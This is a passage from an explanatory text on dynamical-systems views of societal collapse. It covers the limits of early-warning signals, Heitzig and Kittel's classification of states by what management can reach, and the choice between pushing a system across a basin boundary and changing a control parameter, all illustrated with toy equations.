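False alarms can occur even with perfect measurements. In dx/dt = kx − x³, the attractors are at ±√k, and the recovery rate is 2k. As k falls from 1 to 0, recovery slows to a halt, but x drifts smoothly to zero without jumping. Fluctuations can also grow because shocks have become stronger, even if the attractor hasn't changed.

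A fair test of the signals has to include systems that did not collapse, because testing only on famous collapses can make the signals look more reliable than they are. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed this in 2012 by simulating systems that were not approaching a tipping point and picking out the few that collapsed by chance. Warning signals often seemed to appear in those few, because a run of shocks that carries a system out of its basin can look like slowing down.

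Some changes give no warning of this kind:

- A single large shock can throw a system out of its basin while its recovery rate is normal.
- A control parameter can jump past its threshold before anyone has time to measure a slower recovery.
- The boundary can move towards the system without affecting its behaviour near the attractor, as in the Amazon model of Menck and colleagues.

Measuring basin stability or survivability can reveal a boundary that moves in this way. Survivability is the fraction of starting points from which a system never enters an undesirable state, and Hellmann and colleagues suggest that it can sometimes give an earlier warning than basin stability. But both measures require running a model from many starting points, so errors in the equations are again a problem.

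For civilisation as a whole, the records are probably too short. If society takes a century to undo 86% of a disturbance, as the previous section assumed, the variance estimated from a perfect 1,000-year record would have a standard error of about 32%. When h rises from 0 to 0.2, the variance grows by about 52%, which is no larger than the uncertainty in comparing two such records. Faster parts of society, such as financial markets, provide far more data, but a warning about a market doesn't apply to civilisation as a whole. Slow recovery also shows at most that the present attractor is weakening, not which attractor comes next.

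### What can management reach and hold?

In 2016, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues proposed a way to classify states of the world by what intervention could achieve. The analyst divides the state space into desirable and undesirable parts, then specifies the default course, which is what happens without special effort, and management, which is a limited set of actions that can alter that course but not control it completely.

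Kittel and colleagues restated the classification so that a computer can find the regions in a model. They picture the state space as a river where ducklings can swim against a gentle current but cannot climb a waterfall.

| Region | What is possible from there |
|---|---|
| Shelter | the system stays desirable for ever without management |
| Glade | management can reach a shelter without leaving the desirable part |
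| Lake | management can keep the system desirable for ever, but can reach a shelter only through the undesirable part |
| Remaining upstream | management can reach a shelter but cannot otherwise keep the system desirable for ever |
| Backwater | management can keep the system desirable for ever but can never reach a shelter |
| Remaining downstream | management can reach a backwater but not a shelter |
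| Eddy | the system can return to the desirable part again and again but can never stay |
| Abyss | the system can be in the desirable part only a limited number of times |
| Trench | the system can never reach the desirable part |

A basin, by contrast, shows only where the system goes by default. Take dx/dt = x − x³ + h, where h is normally 0 but management can set it anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2, and call the system desirable if x is above 0.5. All desirable states are then in the shelter, because x goes to 1 without help. From any state between −0.21 and 0.5, setting h to 0.2 takes x into the shelter. At −0.21 and below, even the strongest management fails, so those states form a trench. The default basin boundary is at 0, so management can rescue the states between −0.21 and 0 although they are in the bad attractor's basin. If management could raise h to 0.4, there would be no trench.

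In the lake, people must choose between accepting a bad period to reach lasting safety and avoiding it but depending on management forever. In some lakes this choice has a deadline, because the system will soon drift to where one option is gone. Holding economic growth at 2.7% a year in the carbon, output and knowledge model is an example of permanent dependence. It keeps the long-run state within the limits that Kittel and colleagues call desirable, but if the policy lapses, growth returns to 3% and carbon rises past the limit.

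The classification still depends on the rule being right. It also leaves out random shocks, which could push the system out of a shelter. And "reachable" only means that some sequence of actions would work, not that people would agree on it or carry it out. Kittel and colleagues require the target to be reached in finite time but set no maximum, so a state can count as upstream even if reaching the shelter would take 10,000 years.

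### Pushing the system or changing the rule

Managers can move a system to another attractor either by pushing its state across the basin boundary without changing the rule, or by changing a control parameter until the unwanted attractor disappears.

With h at 0, pushing x from −1 to any point above 0 is enough, and x then goes to +1 by itself. Planning the push requires knowing the present state, where the boundary is and which way to push. The direction matters more as the number of variables grows. In Groisman's ring of 10,000 oscillators, a push in a typical direction has to be about 24 times as large as one in the best direction to reach the edge of the basin. The Polycrisis team's plan to enter the Hope basin by 2040 is a push of this kind, aimed at a target close to a boundary.

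Changing the control parameter requires different knowledge. If people raise h to 0.4, the lower attractor disappears and x moves towards the upper one from any starting point, so they don't need to know which basin the system is in. They do need to know which quantity is the control parameter, where its threshold is and what other attractors the change might create or destroy. History is a poor guide to this if the parameter has never been near the threshold.

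The carbon-cycle model that Hellmann and colleagues took from earlier work has such a threshold. When people take carbon from the land at a rate below about 0.35 in the model's units, the only attractor is a state with living vegetation, and every starting point leads there. Above that rate, the number of attractors changes and some starting points no longer lead to recovery. Keeping the rate below 0.35 therefore removes the bad outcome without requiring anyone to locate a basin boundary, though the planet might still pass through a near-desert state before recovering.

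A smaller change in a parameter can also put the world in the other basin by moving the boundary past the present state. Making renewables cheaper does this in Kittel and colleagues' model. Both attractors remain, so people again need to know the present state.

A policy also has to last long enough to move x past 0. If h rises from 0 to 0.4 while x is at −1, x takes about 17 units of time to reach 0. After that, people can set h back to 0, and x still goes to +1 because of hysteresis. If they set it back after 15 units, x is only at about −0.4 and falls back to −1. If h rises to 1 instead, x reaches 0 in about 1.4 units, so a stronger policy could be much shorter.

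Suppose people have the threshold wrong and it is really 0.45. Holding h at 0.4 would then raise the lower attractor only slightly, however long the policy lasted. This failure could be hard to tell from success, because x hardly moves for much of the 17 units even when the policy works. So people might give up on a policy that was about to succeed, or persist for generations with one that never could.
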